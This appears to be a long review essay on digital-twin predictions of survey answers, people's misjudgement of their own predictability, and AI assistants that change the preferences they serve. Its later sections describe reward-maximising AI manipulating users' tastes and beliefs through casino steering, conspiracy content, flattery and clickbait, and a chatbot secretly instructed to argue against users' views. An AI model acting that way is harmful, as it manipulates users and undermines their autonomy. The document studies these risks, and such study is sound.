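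A test over a longer period gave modest results. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a panel of Dutch households that answers surveys year after year in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* They built twins from people's answers before 2023 and used them to predict the same people's answers from 2023 onwards. On the panel's regular questions, about topics such as health, work and politics, a model with no personal information matched the person's answer exactly 47.8% of the time. Giving the best model 34 background facts about each person raised this to 51.5%, and adding the person's survey history raised it to 53.6%.

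These figures probably understate how predictable people are over several years. For the regular questions, the twins' survey history came from one-off surveys on other subjects, so it did not include the person's answer to the same question a year earlier, which would often be the best clue. Without a retest, it is also hard to judge how many of the remaining answers anyone could have predicted.

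The twins matched the overall spread of people's answers best on questions about family, politics and religion, and did worse on social life, leisure and personality. Individual predictions were least accurate for people whose answers were unusual. These findings are discouraging for using AI to book holidays, particularly for people with uncommon tastes.

Predicting what will happen to someone differs from predicting their opinions. Salganik and colleagues (2020) used a mass collaboration among scientists to measure how predictable life outcomes are, and Lundberg and colleagues (2024) examined why such predictions fail. A twin that predicts Ingrid's views on religion well may still fail to predict that she will get a new job or have a child.

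Some evidence also suggests that digital twins make little use of the date. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used a survey that questioned the same people repeatedly during the COVID-19 pandemic. They told the models when each survey took place, what stage the pandemic had reached and what was in the news. The models usually recognised the dates and events, but their accuracy barely changed. Gemma 4's accuracy stayed between 78.4% and 78.8% in every condition of the main analysis. Either the news had little effect on people's answers to these questions or the models could not work out whom it would affect.

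High overall accuracy does not show whether a model can predict changes of mind, because most people do not change. On the General Social Survey's question about abortion after rape, a model that repeated everyone's first answer would have correctly predicted 89% of the second answers but been wrong about every person whose answer had changed. To find out whether AI can predict changes, researchers would have to score it separately on the people who changed, much as *HorizonBench* did with simulated users, and use a third interview to check which changes lasted.

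## Studies of whether people underestimate their own predictability

One claim in the case against constant monitoring is that people are more predictable than they think. Tests with digital twins show roughly how well an AI can predict people, at least in surveys, but not how well people expect it to. A direct test would measure both. Researchers would ask a participant how many of her next ten choices an AI could predict after interviewing her for two hours, then count how many it predicted correctly. If she said four and the AI got seven right, she underestimated her predictability. The question would have to specify what information the AI has about her, because she might reasonably expect her sister to do better than a stranger. The best-known studies measured only one of the two, or something close to it, so the evidence for the claim is indirect.

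### How predictable people say they are

Pronin and Kugler (2010), in *People believe they have more free will than others*, asked 50 American students to rate from 1 to 7 how predictable certain decisions were in advance, such as the choice of a degree subject or a career. According to Inside Science's *Everyone Thinks Everyone Else Has Less Free Will* (2010), students rated their own lives about one point less predictable than their roommates'. In two further experiments, restaurant workers and students thought more paths were open to them than to their peers. These included bad paths, so the participants were not simply flattering themselves. In the last experiment, 58 students described what would determine someone's behaviour on a Saturday night or after college. They expected their own behaviour to depend mostly on their intentions and desires, and a roommate's mostly on personality.

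Chandrashekar, Permut and colleagues (2024), in *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others*, repeated the first experiment three times, registering their plans in advance. The last of these studies compared people who rated one life with people who rated two. In the table, a positive d means people rated their own decisions as less predictable than someone else's.

| Participants | Lives each person rated | Own life | Other's life | d (95% interval) |
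|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 Hong Kong students | One | 3.63 | 4.34 | 0.84 (0.23 to 1.46) |
| 126 US students | One | 4.25 | 4.57 | 0.30 (−0.05 to 0.66) |
| 424 US students on the survey site Prolific | One | 3.27 | 3.58 | 0.33 (0.14 to 0.52) |
| 434 US students on Prolific | Both | 3.44 | 3.44 | 0.00 (−0.10 to 0.10) |

The original experiment had a d of 1.08, while the three comparisons in which each person rated only one life have a combined d of 0.36. With an effect of that size, if one student rates her own life and another rates a friend's, the first will give the lower score about 60% of the time. The effect was clearer for future decisions than for past ones, for which no sample showed a significant difference. Another 437 people on Prolific took a version that the researchers reported separately because it contained an oversight. Their results did not support the original finding either.

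Even a large gap between people's ratings of themselves and their roommates would not show that they underestimate their own predictability. Suppose an observer could correctly guess 60% of anyone's major decisions. A ten-point gap could come from people who estimate 50% for themselves and 60% for their roommates, and so underestimate their own predictability, or from people who estimate 60% and 70%, and so are right about themselves but overestimate their roommates' predictability. The students' ratings are even harder to check, because a 3 on a seven-point scale does not correspond to any particular rate of correct guesses.

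The lower rating could sometimes be the accurate one. The questions covered matters that are hard to forecast, such as whom someone would marry and where they would live. A student who nearly chose law over history also knows how close the decision was, while her roommate saw only the result. Chandrashekar and colleagues add that participants may have been thinking about how bad other people are at predicting rather than about their own freedom.

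They suggest that people who rated both lives noticed the inconsistency and corrected it. But the shared rating of 3.44 is about halfway between the two ratings that people gave separately, so people seem to have moved each rating towards the other, which does not show which one was mistaken. Some gaps between self and other are also partly justified. *When thinking you are better leads to feeling worse*, a study of how far people restricted their behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic, found that those who thought they were restricting themselves more than their peers generally were, though by less than they believed.

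### Predictions by the person, by acquaintances and by computers

Researchers can settle which prediction is better by waiting to see what people do. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, describes several experiments of this kind that he ran with Nicholas Epley:

| Behaviour | People's prediction for themselves | Prediction for their peers | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
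| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating with a partner in a laboratory game | 84% | 64% | 61% |

The predictions for peers were closer every time. A group average can be correct even when the guesses about individuals are wrong, as happened with some digital twins, so Dunning also reports correlations. In one of the voting studies, other students received five pieces of information about a person's view of the election. Their predictions correlated with whether that person voted at 0.48, compared with 0.51 for people's predictions about themselves. This is good evidence that a few facts can be enough to predict a person's behavior nearly as well as the person can, although both sets of predictions left about three quarters of the variation unexplained.

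People like to think they would choose each of these three behaviours. Ingrid has less reason to flatter herself about whether she will pick a lake or a city, so her forecast might be more accurate. The error also varies between cultures. Dunning describes a study at a summer school on Mallorca in which children said how many sweets they would give away if asked. A week later, children from more individualist countries such as Britain gave away far fewer than they had predicted, while those from more collectivist countries such as Spain gave away about as many as they had predicted.

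Misjudging what one will do is also different from misjudging how predictable one is. An experiment by Emily Balcetis and Dunning comes closer to measuring the second. Students read about a research assistant who spilled a box of jigsaw pieces, and estimated how likely they would be to help if they were alone or in a group of three. They put their own chance at about 90% either way, but expected other people's rate of helping to fall from 72% alone to 50% in a group. When the researchers staged the accident, 50% of people helped when alone and 23% in a group, so the students had correctly expected a group to reduce helping but had not applied this to themselves.

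Dunning reports a similar result for a service that gave people savings tips and monitored their finances. People expected it to have almost no effect on whether they kept to their own budgets, but thought it would make others 17% more likely to keep to theirs. It actually made people about 11% more likely to do so. These two experiments are the best support for the claim about predictability, because they show people overlooking an influence that would help someone else predict their behavior. But both experiments measure average effects, so someone who knows that being in a group discourages helping still can't identify which students will help.

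People who know someone well can predict that person's everyday behaviour as accurately as the person can. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl (2008) had participants wear a small audio recorder that sampled the sounds around them for four days. They used the recordings to measure how often participants did things such as talk, laugh or argue, and compared the results with ratings by the participants and by their closest friends and relatives. The friends and relatives were as accurate as the participants. For many behaviours, each set of ratings contained information that the other lacked, so combining them would have predicted behaviour better than using only one.

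The recordings resolved a problem in earlier research. In laboratory studies, other people's ratings had tended to predict behaviour better than self-ratings. In one, observers' records of how someone behaved correlated at 0.44 with ratings by acquaintances and 0.28 with the person's own. In studies of daily life, self-ratings had predicted behaviour better, but these studies relied on people's own reports of what they did, which gave self-ratings an unfair advantage.

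Whether people judge themselves better than others do depends on what is being judged. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person*, proposed that people are better judges of their own traits when those traits are hard to observe, such as a tendency to worry, while others are better judges of traits that carry praise or blame. She tested this with 165 volunteers, according to WashU's *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010). In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, she writes that people's views of their own intelligence and looks had almost no relation to reality. Later tests on abilities partly fit her model. *Believing in one's abilities* summarises a series in which others often judged a person's verbal intelligence better than the person did, while people knew more about their own ability to understand themselves and others. Ingrid's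 wish for quiet is hard to observe, so she probably knows more about it than her sister does. Her sister might do just as well at guessing whether Ingrid will go swimming in April.

The best-known comparison with a computer is *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015). The study used personality questionnaires from 86,220 volunteers to train a model to predict their results from the Facebook pages they had liked. MindBlog's *Computers judge personality more* (2015) reports that the model's judgements correlated at 0.56 with the volunteers' answers, compared with 0.49 for judgements by Facebook friends. Because accuracy was measured against the volunteers' own answers, these correlations cannot show that the computer judged people better than they judged themselves. Stronger evidence is that the computer's judgements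 predicted some of the outcomes studied, which included drug use and physical health, better than people's own personality scores did. Neither comparison measures how well the volunteers thought a computer could do, so even this result does not show that they underestimated it.

### The end-of-history illusion

People also seem to underestimate how much they will change, which is a reason to check their preferences more often. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argue that people of all ages know they have changed a lot but expect to change little in the future. They recruited most of their more than 19,000 participants through the website of a French television programme. Some participants described how they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how they would change over the next ten. The researchers compared, for example, the predictions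 of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds, so that both concerned the same decade of life.

Predicted change was smaller than remembered change for personality, values and preferences. The questions about preferences, which 7,130 people answered, are the most relevant to an assistant. They covered people's favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday, and their best friend. The gap between predicted and remembered change was smaller among older participants but did not disappear. In another study, 170 people said how much they would pay for a concert. The average was $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, and $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago play next week.

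Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that the research relies on people's memories instead of data on actual change. People might exaggerate how much they have changed and be right about the future. Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated this and compared their results with a survey that measured the personalities of 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where 1 means no change, the Americans scored 0.52. In Quoidbach and colleagues' own results, remembered change scored 0.51 and predicted change scored 0.65, which suggests that people remembered past change accurately but underestimated future change.

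That comparison is less decisive than it seems, because answers given ten years apart also differ through noise. If the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.8, for instance, a true stability of 0.65 would appear in the survey as

0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52

Rating one's present and future selves in one sitting probably introduces less noise of this kind. In that case, the predictions could have been about right and the memories exaggerated. This doubt applies less to the questions about favourites, since few people forget who their best friend was.

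Those questions have a different problem, which the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg pointed out and Berreby explains. Someone can expect to change without knowing how. Suppose each of Ingrid's five favourites has a 40% chance of changing within ten years. Her best guess for each one is that it will stay the same, so she predicts no changes, although on average two will occur. A comparison with people ten years older would make her look biased even though she reasoned correctly. Results in the paper's supplement partly support this objection. Participants answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which the researchers then reduced to two categories. On the full scale, which let people express doubt, the standardised effect was 0.06 instead of 0.19, though still statistically significant.

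Quoidbach and colleagues also asked 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, as a person, and reported past change again exceeded predicted change. This question avoids Ellenberg's objection but is open to Jarrett's, because it relies on memory. The concert prices largely avoid both, because people can lower a price to allow for doubt and need only remember the name of a band. But the prices were hypothetical, and a band that was popular ten years ago may have got worse or become cheaper to see.

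Newer evidence suggests that people underestimate change in others as well as in themselves, at least in personality. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 American adults how much 25 characteristics change on average between the ages of 15 and 90. Participants put all five main personality traits among the seven most stable. In surveys that followed 166,971 people in four countries, these traits changed about as much as most of the other characteristics, including self-esteem and life satisfaction. The finding concerns population averages and does not cover tastes, so it supports only part of the end-of-history claim.

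### Open futures and settled tastes

People can regard their futures as unusually open and still expect to stay much the same, because the two beliefs concern different things. Pronin and Kugler's students rated events such as where they would live, while Quoidbach's participants predicted their own traits, values and favourites. Ingrid can be unsure which country she will live in ten years from now and certain that she will still love lakes. She could be wrong about both if her age and occupation make the move easy to predict and her tastes change after it.

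Both errors could come from giving too much weight to present intentions. Dunning argues that people see their own actions as the product of their aspirations and plans, but see other people's as subject to outside pressures. If Ingrid consults only her intentions, she will overlook both the low October prices that make her next booking predictable and the events that may later change her intentions. This explanation is plausible but untested, since neither team measured both errors in the same people.

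The errors affect different kinds of instruction. If Ingrid says she will hike every day at the lake, her record on earlier holidays may be a better guide to what she will do than her plan. If she tells her assistant to book a lake holiday every Easter, she may be overestimating how long she will want one. Surveys that follow people for years find that most lasting changes are small, so the assistant need not doubt her instruction a month later, but it should ask her again before it books the fifth holiday.

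## Models and experiments on AI that changes the preferences it serves

Ingrid's assistant will have booked four holidays for her before it asks about the fifth, and those four may have shaped her answer. An assistant built to keep her satisfied can look for holidays that suit her, or it can steer her tastes towards holidays that are easy to find. Either would leave her satisfied, and even an accurate reading of her current preferences would not show which it had done.

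Carroll and colleagues make this point with a second version of their story about Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food. Here, developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health does this better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly, feeling content and approving of the assistant's influence, although she might have found this outcome horrifying when she made her original request.

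### A model in which the AI can change the reward

AI researchers often describe a task with several steps as a *Markov decision process*. At each step, the AI takes an action, gets a reward and moves from one state to another. It tries to collect as much reward as it can over a fixed number of steps, known as the *horizon*. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, which has five parts:

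- the states s, such as which holidays are on sale
- the actions a that the AI can take
- a preference parameter θ, which stands for everything that affects how the person judges outcomes, including beliefs and moods
- a transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of each next state and each next value of θ
- a reward R_θ(s, a, s′), which depends on θ

The AI's action appears in the transition rule, so the AI can change the person as well as the world. The reward depends on θ, so the same lake holiday can score differently before and after the person changes. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single plan is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

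Suppose the assistant plans Ingrid's outings for ten weekends. A lake trip is worth 5 points to her, so ten trips total 50. The assistant could instead spend the first two weekends introducing her to casinos. Those two weekends are worth nothing to her, but they change her taste so that each of the remaining eight, spent at a casino, is worth 10, for a total of 80. By her old taste, a casino weekend is worth only 1, so the same plan scores 8.

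An assistant that adds up her satisfaction as she experiences it will choose the casinos. Most people would object to that, but not because of the sums alone, which would be the same if she had spent the two dull weekends on sailing lessons and the other eight sailing happily. In that case, the assistant would be a good teacher. Carroll and colleagues likewise show that the AI's influence can seem desirable when the same mathematics is given a different story.

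They compare eight objectives that an AI could pursue when preferences can change. The table applies each one to the choice between lakes and casinos. It assumes that without the assistant, Ingrid would have kept her taste for lakes and found trips worth 4 points each.

| Objective | How it scores a plan | Result for Ingrid |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the taste she has each weekend | Casinos, 80 to 50 |
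| Final reward | By the taste she ends up with | Casinos, 80 to 50 |
| Initial reward | By the taste she started with | Lakes, 50 to 8 |
| Privileged reward | By one taste that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| Natural shifts reward | By the taste she would have had without the AI | Lakes, 50 to 8 |
| Constrained real-time reward | By her current taste, among plans that do not alter how her tastes develop | Lakes, since the casino plan is not allowed |
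| Myopic reward | By her current taste, one weekend at a time | Lakes, 5 to 0 on the first weekend |
| ParetoUD | By every taste she could have, each of which must rate the plan at least as highly as having no AI | Casinos ruled out, since her old taste gives them 8 and no AI 40 |

Real-time and final reward both give an AI a reason to influence users' preferences. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning come close to real-time reward, because they usually count clicks or other engagement, which reflect what users prefer at the time. A click counts the same even if the system created the taste behind it. In one of Carroll's examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who would rather not see them. He scores the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores each later one at +100. Over three steps, the total is 100, compared with 0 for leaving him alone.

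Under final reward, Bob's original view doesn't count, so influencing him is worthwhile even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues liken this objective to the usual method of training chatbots, since raters judge an answer after reading it. A chatbot can then improve its score by flattering the rater or hiding information.

A system can also improve its results by making people more predictable. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, warn that AI agents could acquire hidden incentives to do this. The tests with digital twins avoid the problem because the AI could not influence the people whose answers it predicted. An assistant that spends years choosing what Ingrid sees could become better at predicting her partly by narrowing her tastes.

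Initial reward seems safer because the AI cannot raise its score by changing the person's preferences. One danger is *lock-in*. If a therapy chatbot takes its reward function from a patient who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it may keep encouraging those patterns even though he would have come to question them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, it will try to keep him one. Retraining it later may not help, because Bob will still express the preferences it has preserved.

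Optimizing initial reward can also lead an AI to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one would not make him happy. His AI can motivate him to become a poet, and should do so according to his initial preferences. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores every further step at −10, but the AI keeps encouraging him because only his earlier ambition counts. Privileged reward can fail in the same way, and someone must first decide which of his preferences is correct. Averaging them, as Pettigrew proposes, would still require someone to choose the weights.

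The objectives designed to limit an AI's influence tend to rule out much of what it could usefully do. Under natural shifts reward, the AI doesn't try to help people develop better preferences than they would have had anyway, and it can still push the reluctant poet into his career. Constrained real-time reward forbids any change to how a person's preferences develop, so in most of Carroll's examples the AI can only do nothing. ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") permits influence that all of the person's possible selves would accept. They rarely agree that much, and in Bob's case they would all accept only inaction. Kanwal and Tran expect that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real situations too.

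The model assumes that the AI knows every reward function the person could have and how each action would change it. The objectives can fail even with that knowledge, so closer monitoring of Ingrid would not solve the problem. Carroll's examples are deliberately simple. They prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would fail with real users.

### Why a short horizon is only a partial safeguard

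An assistant that plans only a few weekends ahead has less reason to change Ingrid's tastes. Over three weekends, the casino plan gives her one good weekend, worth 10, while lakes give her 15. Over H weekends, casinos win if

10(H − 2) > 5H

which is true for any H above 4. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two possible reward functions and a change that cannot be reversed. If the person's average reward per step would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that maximises real-time reward will cause the change once its horizon is long enough. The initial cost is fixed, so a long enough run of better steps will always repay it.

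Shortening the horizon also prevents an AI from learning, during training, any influence that takes more steps than the horizon contains. But some influence takes only one step and is rewarded immediately. Suppose a misleading headline about a secret lake is worth 7 points to Ingrid today, compared with 5 for an honest recommendation, but leaves her so distrustful that every later recommendation is worth 3. A system that maximizes points over one step will show her the headline, while one that maximizes them over ten steps will recommend honestly, because honesty totals 50 points and the headline leads to only 34. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this kind of clickbait.

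A designer therefore has to know whether slow manipulation or quick tricks are the greater risk in a particular product. A short horizon makes slow manipulation less likely but can hide the long-term harm of a quick trick. It also makes the system worse at tasks whose benefits take time to appear, such as teaching someone to sail.

### How an out-of-date assistant can hold its user back

An assistant may also change people without any incentive to do so. Tomašev and colleagues model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant with a stored picture of the user's values. After each step, the assistant moves the picture part of the way towards what the user values now:

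new picture = (1 − λ) × old picture + λ × current values

Experience pulls the user towards the values that would suit her present circumstances, with strength w. The assistant pulls her back towards its estimate of her values, with strength α, because she relies on it and it keeps acting on that estimate. The full model also includes friends and random exploration.

If Ingrid's circumstances change at a steady rate v and she has no friends to influence her, these rules imply that her values will eventually trail behind what would suit her by

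lag = (v / w) × (1 + α/λ)

Without the assistant, α is zero and the lag is v/w. With an α of 0.2, the lag is five times as long if the assistant corrects 5% of its error at each step, and 1.4 times as long if it corrects half. An assistant that serves old preferences can therefore slow down a change it has failed to notice. This is a reason for it to update its estimate of Ingrid's preferences regularly, by observing her or asking her.

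Tomašev and colleagues conclude that alignment that does not adapt could lock in values that no longer suit people. They also describe a *trust trap*, in which people use an assistant more when its picture of their values matches their current ones. A user may therefore keep using an assistant that agrees with them even if both are badly out of step with the world. These conclusions depend on α, which the researchers assume rather than estimate from data. If assistants barely influence their users, the lag hardly changes.

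### Proposals for telling acceptable change from unacceptable change

A common proposal is that AI should serve the preferences people would have if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. If Ingrid wants Lisbon only because she wrongly believes it has a lake, telling her the truth changes her preference, and she would probably welcome the change. The proposal fails when neither preference is better informed than the other. Someone who has taken up a new way of life, or adapted to an oppressive environment, may have made no factual mistake that an assistant could correct.

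For such cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rely on their ideal of a good assistant. It admits when it is unsure what someone wants and does not pretend to know the answer to a hard choice. It lets people's values grow through acceptable kinds of exploration and reflection, without manipulating or restricting them. Developers could train systems on people's judgements of how an assistant should behave, as some already do. The main difficulty is that this description does not specify which kinds of exploration and reflection are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to settle the standards collectively.

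They also point out that following instructions is no protection by itself. An assistant that aims for the highest total score across many tasks can gain by persuading its user to give it easier ones. To prevent this, they suggest building systems that have no preference between sequences of instructions, but admit that nobody yet knows how to do so at scale.

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that designers must distinguish legitimate from illegitimate changes in values. An AI can fail by causing an illegitimate change or by preventing a legitimate one. *The Value Change Problem*, a related series of posts, bases the case on three premises: values are malleable, some changes seem fine and others wrong, and AI can increasingly affect how people's values develop. One criterion Ammann proposes is how much the person determined the change herself. By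 that standard, the sailing lessons Ingrid asked for are easier to defend than the casino visits her assistant arranged to raise its score. But Alice chose both to bind her later self and to break free, so this criterion alone can't determine which request the assistant should obey.

Kanwal and Tran would instead limit how much change a system may cause, with a rule they call *bounded influence*. The rule compares the preferences Ingrid is expected to have under the system with those she would have under a baseline such as minimal intervention. The gap between them may not exceed a limit δ at any step, and the gaps across all steps may not total more than a budget B.

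In the casino plan, Ingrid's taste can be scored from 0 for lakes to 1 for casinos. If the plan takes her to 0.5 on the first weekend and to 1 for the other nine, the gaps add up to 9.5, so a budget of 3 would rule it out. The same budget would forbid a lasting shift of 0.4, since ten weekends of it add up to 4. Any permanent change, however small, will eventually exceed a fixed budget. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits how far her taste may be from the baseline at any one time, however quickly it got there.

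They leave the baseline, the distance measure and the limits for others to choose, and acknowledge that these choices involve value judgements. They suggest comparing a teaching system's influence with a human tutor's. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is a poor standard for someone whose preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, because keeping to it would preserve the harm.

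Bounded influence is one of five constraints they propose. Another, *reflective endorsement*, requires that people would approve in hindsight of what happened. Bob would approve once converted, so this constraint alone would not detect the manipulation. A third requires that a system not make people's factual beliefs less accurate on average. That would probably protect Bob, but not Ingrid, who could learn to love casinos without believing anything false about them.

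### Experiments on how far AI moves people

Research on political persuasion gives some idea of how much an AI can change people's views. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Participants then exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes and rated the policy again. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, AI shifted their ratings by about 13 points. Elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and had three weeks to prepare, shifted them by 8. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people.

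The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, but about 12 when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human message length and typing speed. Under those limits, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart.

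These participants had agreed to a conversation in which someone would try to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built their own chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used an unmodified version, and some of this second group had a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

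The covert campaign moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a margin of error that includes zero. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. Velez and colleagues also measured the effects in standard deviations:

| What the chatbot did | Change in attitude |
|---|---|
| Argued covertly about basic income for eight weeks | 0.034 |
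| The same, estimated for people who received the arguments | 0.068 |
| Gave a favourable slant when people discussed social media | 0.168, falling to 0.101 after three weeks |
| Argued openly about basic income in one conversation | 0.36 |

The covert version had few opportunities to persuade people. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. When it raised the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose usage habits gave it more chances to bring up basic income had more than twice as many persuasive conversations but changed their minds no more than others did.

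Participants who used the covert version rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would risk losing more users, but the differences in this experiment were only about 0.1 to 0.15 points on a five-point scale, so many people probably noticed nothing.

The comparison between 1 point and 21 exaggerates the lasting difference, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 of their participants again five to ten months later. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Most of the effect of a single conversation therefore seems to fade. An assistant that talks to someone every day could renew it, but neither experiment tested repeated open persuasion.

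### Whether opinions stand in for preferences

Opinions about policy are an imperfect proxy for the preferences an assistant serves. Someone who has always wanted less poverty may start to support basic income after hearing evidence that it works, without changing how she ranks outcomes. Answers also vary without any persuasion, as they did in the kidney-allocation study, though comparison with a control group largely removes that problem here.

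People can test their tastes against experience, but they can rarely do this with their policy opinions. Few participants will ever receive a basic income, whereas Ingrid learns what a casino weekend is like by going on one. Arguments alone would probably do less to change a taste she has tested many times. But an assistant that makes bookings can also change her experiences, and these persuasion experiments varied only what the AI wrote. Kanwal and Tran cite a Facebook experiment on 689,003 people that comes closer to testing this, because it changed which posts users saw without trying to persuade them of anything. It shifted the emotions they expressed, but that doesn't show that it changed what they wanted.

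Hackenburg and colleagues also let participants donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The AI had changed what people chose on the day, but there was no sign of a lasting change in how much they wanted to give. Hackenburg and colleagues add that effects on attitudes and on behaviour could be uncorrelated in earlier research, so how much people's opinions shift is a poor guide to how much their choices shift.

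In one respect, the 1-point result probably understates what a personal assistant could do. The covert chatbot had to wait for basic income to come up, but Ingrid brings up holidays herself whenever she wants one. Her situation is closer to the test about social media, in which Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss that topic and the chatbot only had to slant its answers. The effect in that test was about five times as large as in the covert campaign, and more than half of it remained three weeks later.

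In all these persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI what to argue for. The experiments therefore show how far an AI can persuade people, but not whether a system trained only to satisfy its users would start changing their preferences on its own. The evidence that one would comes from Carroll's model and from behaviour that fits it, such as flattery by chatbots and clickbait in recommender systems.

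## Whether changing preferences require continuous monitoring

An assistant that aims to serve Ingrid's current tastes has to learn about any change in them, whatever its cause. Whether this requires continuous monitoring depends on how fast her preferences change, how often the assistant acts on them, and how else it can find out. The objection to preference-serving AI is that only continuous monitoring would be enough, but that doesn't follow from the fact that preferences change.

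### The privacy cost of dynamic alignment

One argument for dynamic alignment is that people should be free to change their minds, and a static system could lock in the values they held when developers trained it. A dynamic system would leave them freer, but it needs current information about their preferences. People can provide this themselves, or the system can infer it from their location, browsing and conversations, and perhaps one day from their speech patterns or brain activity.

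Data that reveals a person's preferences tends to reveal other things too. A travel assistant that reads Ingrid's messages and learns she is tired of cities might also learn that she is unhappy at work, which she never agreed to tell it. The same messages would be valuable to a thief. Restricting the assistant's access would protect her but make its guesses about her less accurate.

Someone can accept all this and still prefer dynamic alignment because they think losing the freedom to change is worse than a privacy risk that developers can reduce. The need for current information justifies continuous monitoring only if preferences change too fast for occasional updates, or if people cannot or will not provide the updates themselves.

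### How often a stored preference needs checking

Suppose Ingrid always prefers either lakes or cities, and her preference flips at random, r times a year on average. If the assistant stores a correct answer today, that answer will be wrong after t years if she has flipped an odd number of times. The probability of this is

P(wrong after t years) = (1 − exp(−2rt)) / 2

It starts at zero and levels off at 50%, where the stored answer is no better than a coin toss. If the assistant can tolerate an error rate of ε, it can wait this long between checks:

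t = −ln(1 − 2ε) / (2r)

| How often the preference flips | Wrong after a day | Wrong after six months | Wrong after five years | Time until 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in ten years | under 0.1% | 5% | 32% | 13 months |
| Once a year | 0.3% | 32% | 50% | 41 days |
| Once a day | 43% | 50% | 50% | 2 hours 41 minutes |

Many opinions change more slowly than any of these. On the General Social Survey's question about abortion after rape, about 1.6% of people permanently changed their answer over two years. At that rate, a stored answer would take about 14 years to reach a 10% chance of being wrong. Holiday tastes may well change faster, but even if they flipped once a year, the assistant would need to check only about every six weeks to stay below that 10%.

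The assistant needs to know a preference only when it acts on it, so even the preferences in the bottom row don't require monitoring or a question every few hours, which nobody would put up with. If it orders Ingrid's lunch, it can ask her once at noon, and what she wanted earlier doesn't matter. The assistant therefore never has to check more often than it makes decisions for her, and it can check far less often for preferences that change slowly.

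The formula assumes that a preference is equally likely to flip at any time and in either direction. Real changes often have causes, such as hunger or a new job, and an assistant that knows the cause can time its questions better. The formula also assumes that asking about a preference does not alter it, but Slovic's research gives some reason to doubt this.

The formula's most important assumption is that the stored answer was right when Ingrid gave it. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, and p is the probability from the formula, the stored answer is wrong with probability e + p − 2ep. If e is 10% and p is 5%, that is 14%. Checking more often reduces p, but any single answer, however recent, is still wrong with probability at least e.

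### Asking when the answer matters

An assistant can estimate how much an answer from the user would improve its decision, which decision theorists call the *value of information*, and ask only if this outweighs the bother to the user. It therefore doesn't need to ask questions on a fixed timetable. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to AI agents.

Suppose the right holiday is worth 10 points to Ingrid and the wrong one 2, and the assistant is 70% sure that she wants a holiday by a lake. If it books the lake now, she gets 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 points on average. If it asks first and she answers correctly, she gets 10, so her answer is worth 2.4 points. If the effort of answering reduces her total by half a point, the assistant should still ask. If it were 97% sure, the answer would be worth only 0.24 points and it should just book. The same is true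 at 70% if it is ordering a lunch with a tenth as much at stake.

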